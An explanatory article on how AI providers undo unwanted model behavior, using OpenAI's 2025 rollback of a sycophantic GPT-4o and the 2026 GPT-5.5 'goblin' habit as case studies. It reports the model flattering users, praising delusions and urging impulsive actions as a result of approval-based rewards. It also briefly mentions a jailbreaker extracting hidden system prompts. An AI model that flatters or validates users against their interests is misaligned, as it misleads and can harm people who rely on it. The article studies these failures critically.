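# Undoing AI model behavior: system prompt edits, weight rollbacks, rerouting and version pinning

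## The parts of a deployed AI system that shape its behavior

The provider of an AI model (the company that runs it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude) can change the model's behavior after release, and some changes cause problems. A chatbot may start to flatter its users, or write worse code than it did the week before. The provider can then edit the instructions that precede every conversation, put an earlier version of the model back into service, or send some requests to a different model. Developers who build their own software on the model can stay on a fixed version, but they have to choose this in advance. These remedies act on different parts of the system, described below.

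### From a message to a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training sets the numbers inside that function, called weights, which determine how the model responds to a given input. To produce a reply, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of each token's probability given the input and the tokens before it.

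The input contains much more than the message a user has just typed. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as an assembly of system instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. A simpler division is enough here:

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid s, u, h, x)$$

The reply $y$ is a random draw from a probability distribution. The weights, $\theta$, turn the input into that distribution, and the input has four parts:

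- $s$ is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider or developer places before the user's messages. OpenAI calls a developer's version a developer message, and in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide it ranks above anything the user writes.
- $u$ is the user state: what the provider stores for one user and gives to the model later. It includes saved memories, custom instructions ("keep answers short") and past conversations.
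- $h$ is the history of the current conversation, including the model's own earlier replies.
- $x$ is the message that the user has just sent.

(Tool definitions and retrieved documents have no letter of their own. They can count as part of $s$ or $x$, depending on who supplies them.)

Chatting with a model does not change its weights. A conversation's continuity comes from the application, which rebuilds the input for each reply. A new system prompt therefore takes effect at the next request, even a hundred messages into a conversation. However, $h$ still contains the replies the model wrote under the old prompt.

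Sampling is also random, so the same input can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next. A single bad reply is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, and even weaker evidence about which term changed.

### Why a trained habit sits in the weights

In pre-training, according to Anthropic's description of Claude's training, the model processes large amounts of text until it can predict the likely next word. It learns grammar and basic facts about the world this way, but does not yet respond like an assistant. OpenAI describes the later stages for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals are used to rate them, and the training process adjusts the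 weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

If the reward signals favor flattery, training adjusts the model's weights in ways that make flattery more likely. The tendency is stored in the same vast set of numbers as the model's grammar, arithmetic and all its other abilities, not in a written instruction, so an engineer cannot simply find it and delete it.

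A developer can change a model's weights by training it further or by restoring a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at a particular point in training. Restoring a checkpoint undoes every change made to the weights since it was saved. OpenAI, for example, tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, so returning to the previous checkpoint removes the good adjustments along with the bad one.

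A system prompt can counter a trained habit without removing it. The instruction "do not flatter the user" changes the model's input, and therefore the probabilities of its outputs, but not its weights. The habit may come back wherever the instruction has too little effect.

### The serving stack and the product layer

The formula assumes that the reply is drawn from the distribution that the weights define. Ensuring this is the job of the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and pick each output token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such stack in unusual detail. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimizations. At each step, the system calculates probabilities for the next token and samples from them, usually keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a cumulative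 probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999.

Errors can arise at this stage even when the weights are fine. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Claude's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Running an older checkpoint on the same servers would not have fixed the problem.

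The product layer is everything an application adds around the model, such as its system prompt, default settings and handling of conversation history. It supplies $s$ and controls how much of $u$ and $h$ reaches the model. Its default settings also matter. For example, many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of poor practices in software that uses language models, points out that the default often differs between models and can change without any edit to the customer's code. Users can mistake a lower default for a worse model.

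Routing is the set of rules that decide which model or server answers a request, and it chooses $\theta$ in the formula. One product name can cover several sets of weights, so two people who type the same words into the same application may get replies from different weights.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request names either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model version that the provider offers under a fixed, often dated, name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. Version pinning means that the customer calls a snapshot instead of an alias.

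The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's API *Changelog* records updates to the model behind the name chat-latest on August 6 and October 7, 2026. A developer who used that name got different weights without changing any code. OpenAI advises against relying on chat-latest for production software and, in its prompting guide, strongly recommends pinning such software to snapshots.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, and it says it is a common misconception that undated names always lead to the newest model.

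### Which term each remedy changes

A prompt edit changes $s$. It is the quickest remedy because a prompt is only text, and developers can manage it like code. OpenAI suggests that they use the usual version-control tools to review, ship, compare and roll back prompt changes. The edit affects every request that carries the prompt, but not those from API customers who write their own.

A weight rollback replaces the weights in service with those of an earlier checkpoint, so it changes $\theta$ for everyone who uses the model. The provider loads the older weights onto servers and then moves traffic to them, without reversing any training. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in April 2025, it said that GPT-4o "traffic" was now using the previous version. The move took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. During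 such a move, some requests can still go to the flawed weights.

A rollback can be seen as a routing change that applies to every request. Selective rerouting changes the weights $\theta$ only for some requests, such as those on a sensitive subject or those that had been going to a faulty group of servers. It can be faster and less disruptive than a full rollback, but the rule that selects the requests has to be right, because any request it misses gets the same weights as before.

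Unlike the other three, a pin prevents a change. It keeps $\theta$ fixed for one customer while the provider updates the model for others, which blocks good updates as well as bad ones. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing model name, and releases an updated version under a new one. If the pinned snapshot is flawed, the customer has to switch to the new model name to get the repaired weights.

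Pinning a model version also doesn't freeze the rest of the system. Anthropic's guarantee covers the model's weights and configuration. The request router, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can all still change, and Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Some of these changes are improvements. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing either model's name.

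### What a rollback leaves in place

All of these remedies affect only future replies. The effects of earlier replies, such as a decision someone made on flattering advice, have to be repaired separately. After the image fix, for example, OpenAI recommended that customers retry the affected workflows themselves.

Even for future replies, a rollback restores only the weights, $\theta$. Suppose a provider rolls back a flattering model while a user is forty messages into a conversation. The older weights produce the next reply, but their input still contains twenty flattering replies labeled as the assistant's own, so $h$ and $u$ remain as the flawed version left them. The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from experiments that switch models partway through a task.

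Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last and a second model write the last. They compared the results with those the second model got when it wrote the whole conversation itself. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. In the first test, where each turn adds a checkable instruction about format or wording, switching models changed the final success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. In the second, a series of questions about a passage, it changed a word-overlap score by up to about 4 points out of 100 in either direction. The passage stayed in the input throughout, so the second model could have checked it, but Khraishi and colleagues conclude that it sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier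 model's answers instead.

Most switches had no clear effect. Of the 72 switches in each test, 18 had statistically significant effects in the first and 16 in the second, compared with about four expected by chance. Switching between GPT-5 models barely changed the score on the passage questions, which is mildly reassuring for rollbacks, since they swap two versions of the same model. But some switches within that family had clear effects on the instruction test.

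A larger effect appears in long coding tasks. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a weaker model began fixing a software fault and a stronger one took over. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2%. When Opus took over with Haiku's full transcript in its input, it solved 69.2%, so the switch recovered just under half of the gap. Without the transcript, but with Haiku's edits still in the files, Opus solved 72.4%. The transcript made a larger difference for a pair of GPT-5.6 models, where the switch recovered 36% of the gap with the transcript and 84% without it.

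So the stronger model did better when it did not inherit the weaker one's transcript. This does not hold for every kind of task. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements bit by bit, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the gap with the full transcript in place, probably because it was the first to see the complete request. The comparison with a rollback is also loose, because Ganz and colleagues varied how capable the first model was, not whether it had a bad habit, and an older checkpoint is not a stronger model. Neither experiment measured whether flattery carries over from one set of weights to the next. They do show that $h$ can affect a new model's output, though the effect ranges from none to large.

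A user can clear $h$ by starting a new conversation. The user state is harder to clear because it is designed to persist across conversations. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode reported that user memory had in some cases worsened the effects of sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests), although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

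## GPT-4o, April 2025: a system prompt edit followed by a return to the previous weights

In April 2025 OpenAI responded to a fault in GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, by rewriting ChatGPT's system prompt and then restoring earlier weights. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The fault was sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced ChatGPT's reply to a user's joke business plan for selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and "absolutely brilliant" and, according to VentureBeat (2025), suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled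 anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### The timeline

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". He was already admitting that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering lavishly), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the next two days, and later wrote that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended.

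OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours and reached free users first. On Tuesday, April 29, Altman posted that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

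OpenAI edited the system prompt first, saying it did so to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The rollback took longer because OpenAI gradually moved a very large service's traffic to the older weights.

OpenAI probably intended the prompt edit as a stopgap from the start, to cover the hours that the rollback would need. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Khaleej Times, reports that the company had decided by Sunday to go back to the earlier version (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

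During those hours, assuming the new prompt went to everyone, some users had it with the flawed weights and others had it with the older weights. Two users who disagreed on Tuesday morning about whether ChatGPT was "fixed" could both have been right.

### How training came to favor flattery

OpenAI's explanation concerns the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. Each response gets a score based on whether it is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

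The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how this can happen without anyone touching the primary signal itself. OpenAI has not published its formula, so suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of only two signals:

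$$R(y) = w\, r_{\text{primary}}(y) + (1-w)\, r_{\text{thumbs}}(y)$$

Say the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. With $w = 0.6$, the honest reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66, so training pushes the model toward honesty. With $w = 0.4$, the scores are 0.68 and 0.74, and training pushes it the other way. The primary signal still prefers honesty as strongly as before, but it now loses the vote. (With these numbers the switch comes at $w = 0.5$.)

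OpenAI did not attribute the problem to the thumbs signal alone. The update combined candidate improvements to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but neither reports the experiment needed to settle the matter, retraining the model several times and leaving out one change each time.

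A rollback removes every candidate cause at once, so this uncertainty hardly affects it. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem for developers who want to keep the harmless changes in the next update.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions given to the model before users see it), safety evaluations, and hands-on testing by its own experts. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

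The offline evaluations looked good because none of those that counted toward deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as a person asking for an opinion on a business plan. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

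The A/B tests had a different weakness. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns, all of which were similar to the signal that had just been used in training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the tests were unlikely to catch this fault. Inside OpenAI, the winning candidate was called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By April 2025, return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

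In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Compliments that please a user at first can annoy or harm them within days, but a vote on a single reply records only the initial reaction.

Only the informal check picked up a problem, with expert testers reporting that the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Management chose to rely on the good numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

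### The prompt before and after

OpenAI did not publish either version of the system prompt. The copies in circulation come from elder_plinius, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who gets models to print their hidden instructions and collects the results in a public repository. The repository's file on this edit, CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), is timestamped April 28, the Monday after the edit. Willison compared the two versions line by line using elder_plinius's copies.

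The old system prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation and to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". It also asked for authentic conversation and genuine curiosity. The new prompt dropped all of this. It told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and it asked for professionalism and grounded honesty. The rest barely changed. Both versions limited the model to one follow-up question unless the user wanted more and had the same rule about when to search for a picture instead of generating one.

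Extracted prompts can be unreliable because a model asked to recite its instructions may paraphrase or invent them. These have decent support. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, posted that the company had rolled out a first fix the night before and that it concerned the system message. The timing matches the date on the file. According to Willison, OpenAI later said that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem, which suggests that the line existed. The copies are therefore probably accurate in substance, though their wording may differ slightly from the real prompt.

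OpenAI's comment also corrected a claim that had spread quickly, that the system prompt had caused the sycophancy. McLaughlin had written that the model launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an "antidote". Willison at first wrote that the old prompt had caused the sycophancy, then added the correction. Other observers had reported that the "vibe" line was in the prompt long before the update. If so, earlier weights had run with the same instruction and produced far less flattery, which suggests that the new weights were the cause.

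The old system prompt line may still have made the problem worse, since an instruction to match the user's mood plausibly does more damage in a model that already tends to agree with users. But improvement after a prompt edit is not evidence that the old prompt was at fault, because a prompt can also counteract behavior that comes from the weights.

### What the prompt edit could and could not reach

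Like any prompt edit, this one did not affect developers who wrote their own instructions, and it did not change the model's trained tendency toward sycophancy. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested at the time that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and a prompt change alone will not easily remove it.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, took a similar view in a Reddit Q&A just after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said that system prompts can shape tone and adherence to policy but are too blunt to steer subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully, so OpenAI was relying more on changes to training.

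The edit ruled out "ungrounded" flattery, which left the model to judge in each case whether praise was warranted. If training had shifted the model toward rating every plan highly, it could follow the instruction exactly and still tell someone, in a more businesslike tone, that a bad plan was good. A stricter prompt, such as "never praise the user", would have prevented more of the flattery but also withheld praise from people who had earned it.

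How well did the edit work? OpenAI claimed only that it was meant to reduce much of the harm, and published no figures. A natural measure is the reversal share, the fraction of the unwanted behavior, measured above its earlier level, that a remedy removes:

$$\text{reversal share} = \frac{b_{\text{flawed}} - b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{flawed}} - b_{\text{earlier}}}$$

Here $b$ is the rate of the behavior on some fixed test, before the update, during the fault and after the remedy. For the prompt edit, $b_{\text{after}}$ would have to be measured on the flawed weights with the new prompt. ChatGPT used that combination by default for less than a day before the rollback began to replace it, and OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process that it could have rerun immediately. The edit both removed an instruction to mirror the user and added a ban on flattery, so even a good before-and-after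 measurement would not have shown which change helped.

It is also unclear whether the new prompt stayed in use after the rollback. OpenAI described the edit as temporary, but it also listed system prompts among the things it would refine to steer the model away from sycophancy. If the new prompt was still in place on April 29, users got the old weights with a new prompt rather than the old ChatGPT, and that combination had not been in general use before that week.

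### A rollback returns a bundle

The April update changed more than the model's personality. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the April 25 entry lists changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and a more proactive manner that guides conversations "toward productive outcomes". OpenAI's later account also mentions fresher data. In the April 29 entry, OpenAI says simply that it had reverted the most recent update. To the extent that the improvements were in the weights, the rollback removed them along with the flattery.

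Two weeks later, on May 12, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would more reliably call the image-generation tool when a user wanted an image. The edit changed that one behavior and left the rest of the model alone, which a rollback cannot do.

The further back a provider goes, the more it gives up. These are the GPT-4o updates that OpenAI listed for ChatGPT in the half year before the rollback:

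| Update | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | More natural writing; better work with uploaded files |
| January 29, 2025 | Training data up to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better image understanding; gains in math, science and coding; more emoji |
| March 27, 2025 | Better instruction-following and coding; clearer communication style |
| April 25, 2025 | New handling of when to save memories; better problem-solving in technical subjects; more proactive replies |

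Returning to the version in any row undoes the changes in all the rows below it. OpenAI lost about four weeks of improvements by going back to the March version. Going back to January would also have undone the March gains in coding, and going back to November would also have moved the model's knowledge cutoff seven months earlier.

### Whether the restored version was clean

Altman had complained about more than one update, but OpenAI removed only one. He wrote that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though there were some very good parts, as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

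Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, internally named GG, dated from late March and was itself one of the sycophantic versions Altman had meant. By their account, OpenAI went no further back because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's public wording is consistent with this account, since the company promised an earlier version with "more balanced" behavior and never said that version was free of sycophancy.

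Some of the trouble probably began before GG. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out on March 27, so at least some of these people may have been using the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer, well after the rollback. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Times did not sort these cases by model version, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. The cases therefore don't show how much of the harm came from GG, but they make it hard to argue that the problem was limited to April 25 to 29.

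How successful the rollback looks therefore depends on the baseline. In an invented example (OpenAI has released no such series), flattery appears in 10% of the January version's replies on a test, 25% of the March version's and 60% of the April version's. Measured against March, the rollback removes all 35 excess percentage points, a reversal share of 100%. This result is guaranteed because the rollback restores the March weights. Measured against January, the same rollback removes 35 of 50 points, or 70%. A company that says "we have returned to the previous version" is reporting the first figure, but the second is closer to what a user wants to know when asking whether the chatbot has stopped flattering people.

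Outside tests might have settled how sycophantic the restored version was. Steven Adler, who had formerly led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised the issue on May 8 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the launch. The question is fair, because a test only helps if it measures the right behavior and someone has decided beforehand what score is too high. OpenAI had overruled its testers' impressions, and it might have overruled a middling score too.

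*Syco-bench*, built by the developer Tim Duffy, has four parts that test whether a model sides with the user against a friend in an argument, how far its position shifts toward the user's, whether it rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own, and whether it plays along with delusional statements. Duffy ran each model with and without the system prompt from the provider's web interface. This comparison suits the April episode because it separates the effect of the prompt from that of the weights. Running it on the HH and GG weights, each with the old and the new prompt, would have given four scores and shown directly how much each remedy did. OpenAI could have done this internally at any time, but outsiders would have needed access to the flawed weights after the company had withdrawn them.

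OpenAI also had no earlier version that was obviously free of sycophancy. Researchers who tested how models give personal advice found sycophancy in all of them, including GPT-4o, which they used through the API. One of the researchers, Cheng, told VentureBeat that the API was then serving a version from late 2024, which predated both the flawed update and its reversal. Even a rollback of several months would therefore have reduced the problem without eliminating it, and OpenAI would have lost the improvements made in early 2025.

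Crude flattery was also easier to notice than subtle flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, said people were complaining because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If that is right, user complaints are a poor way to judge whether a restored version is free of sycophancy. GG drew far fewer complaints than HH, which may mean that it flattered users less or did so more skillfully.

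OpenAI eventually replaced GG as the default with a newly trained model, GPT-5, in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and missed the old model, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Which API names carried the flawed version

OpenAI offered GPT-4o to developers under several names, most of which were unaffected by the April changes. The dated snapshots kept their weights, and the plain name gpt-4o pointed to a version from late 2024, if Cheng's description is right. A company whose software used any of these names would have seen no change in the last week of April.

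The exception may be chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for the model in ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GG in March, it also put the model into the API under this name. Reports conflict on whether the alias received the April update. The Decoder wrote on April 26 that chatgpt-4o-latest "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model", which would mean HH. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported a day earlier that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers.

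Neowin's report is about this particular update, whereas The Decoder may have been describing how the alias normally works. They can both be true if OpenAI usually moved the alias some days after updating ChatGPT, and this time rolled back the update before moving it. OpenAI's statements about the rollback mention ChatGPT and not the API, which fits Neowin's version slightly better but does not prove it. If the alias did switch to HH, its users had the flawed weights for a few days without the repaired prompt, because developers write their own. They would presumably have returned to GG when OpenAI moved the alias again, and neither switch would have required them to do anything.

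The names also mattered to researchers. In March, OpenAI had said it planned to bring GG's improvements to a dated model in the API in the coming weeks. Until it did, outsiders could call GG only through an alias that OpenAI could redirect at any moment. Researchers outside the company could not pin HH or GG and compare them at their own pace.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Most of the process changes that OpenAI announced on May 2 concern launches. The company said it would treat behavior issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try an update in an opt-in "alpha" phase. If the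 rule on qualitative evidence had been in force in April, the testers' sense that HH was off could have been enough to block its launch.

None of the changes OpenAI promised makes a rollback easier. The company did not promise to keep a known-good checkpoint ready, release personality changes separately from technical ones, or say how far back it would go if the latest two versions were both bad. Separate releases would have helped most in April, because OpenAI could then have removed the personality change and kept the rest. But they would also slow development, and testing each change alone would not have guaranteed safety, since OpenAI suspected that the harm came from the changes in combination.

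In a smaller case, on June 6, 2025, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini, a reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. It was responding to a rise in content flags detected by automated monitoring, rather than to an outcry from users as in April. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because content flags were already counted automatically and nobody at OpenAI had been keeping a running count of flattery in April.

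OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to include known limitations when it did. It has partly kept this promise. In January 2026 it published a note about a change to GPT-5.2's personality prompt, the kind of edit that outsiders had to extract by trickery in April 2025. Its note on a June 2025 voice update listed known limitations, but its notes on later changes to the style of its standard chat models, in February, March and May 2026, do not. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, 2026, it also accidentally lowered a setting it had meant to leave alone. It explained this publicly on February 4, the day it restored the setting.

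The commercial pressure that had favored HH also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a memo linked to his message included the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The new rules give OpenAI's testers grounds to stop a model that people enjoy too much, but the testers have to apply them while the company is still trying to increase usage.

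## GPT-5.5 and the goblins: a prompt instruction against a trained habit

In April 2026, a year after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI again wrote a prompt instruction against a habit that came from training. Its new model, GPT-5.5, kept bringing up goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated conversations. OpenAI did not roll back GPT-5.5, so the instruction had to work for as long as people used the model, whereas GPT-4o's prompt edit only had to cover the hours before a rollback.

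The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". A single mention does no harm, but the habit is useful to study because a word is easy to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) also traces the habit from one reward signal to a later model's training data, which is more than the company ever published about the causes of GPT-4o's flattery.

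### The rise before GPT-5.5

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though these percentages don't show how common the words were. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

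GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI investigated again and found that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Each personality put different instructions in the system prompt. Nerdy's instructions were to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

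Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Removing the Nerdy personality still would not have solved the problem, because a third of the mentions came from the other 97.5% of responses, which never contained the Nerdy prompt. If every Nerdy user had switched to another personality and seen goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their former level.

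### From a reward to the next model's training data

The Nerdy prompt explains some of the goblins, since a model told to be playful tends to use playful metaphors. It does not explain why goblin mentions kept rising from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the rise came from training its models to follow personality instructions.

To check, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent (a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands). Codex helped staff compare outputs that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal that stood out was the one designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. A signal unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

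The 76.2% is a count of datasets and says nothing about how large the bonus was. It also doesn't prove that the signal favored the word itself, because outputs with a goblin in them may have been more playful throughout. For training, this makes little difference. OpenAI has not published its exact method, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning each output $y$ changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

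$$\Delta\theta \propto A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$$

Here $s$ and $x$ are again the system prompt and the user's message, and $A(y)$ is the output's score minus the average. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the output more likely. An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a high score pushes up the probability of every token in it. If a paragraph scores well because it is witty, the word "goblin" in it gets the same push as the other words.

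The formula also shows how the habit could spread. OpenAI applied the reward only when $s$ was the Nerdy prompt, but the update changes $\theta$, which produces every reply under every prompt. OpenAI tracked creature mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. When two rates grow by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same, so the habit can still look specific to the Nerdy prompt while it spreads. In an invented example, both rates triple, with Nerdy replies going from 78 to 234 mentions per 10,000 and other replies going from 1 to 3.

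According to OpenAI, later training can then reinforce the habit in a loop:

1. The reward gives playful replies high scores.
2. Some of those replies contain "goblin", so the word becomes more likely along with the style.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts, the replies that a model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to reproduce those examples, goblins included, and becomes more likely to use the word again.

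After the fourth step, the habit no longer depends on the reward. The model imitates the examples whatever the reason someone chose them, and the examples can go into the training data of a different model. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, namely raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

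OpenAI did not say how many examples it found or which model had written them. It also did not measure how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the data and how much from the reward, which it had not yet identified when GPT-5.5's training began. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint does not change the training examples, so the next model trained on them can pick up the habit again.

### Three remedies

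OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This changed the prompt for a small group of users, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before it answers, mentioned goblins less as a result. The retirement did not change the weights, so it could not affect goblin mentions in other replies. It also removed a style that some people had chosen and presumably liked.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Of the three remedies, only this one addressed the cause, but it could help only models that had not yet been trained. The filtering also needed some judgment, because removing every example that mentions an animal would discard ordinary biology, as the frogs suggest, and checking for only a few listed words would miss the same style of metaphor with a different creature.

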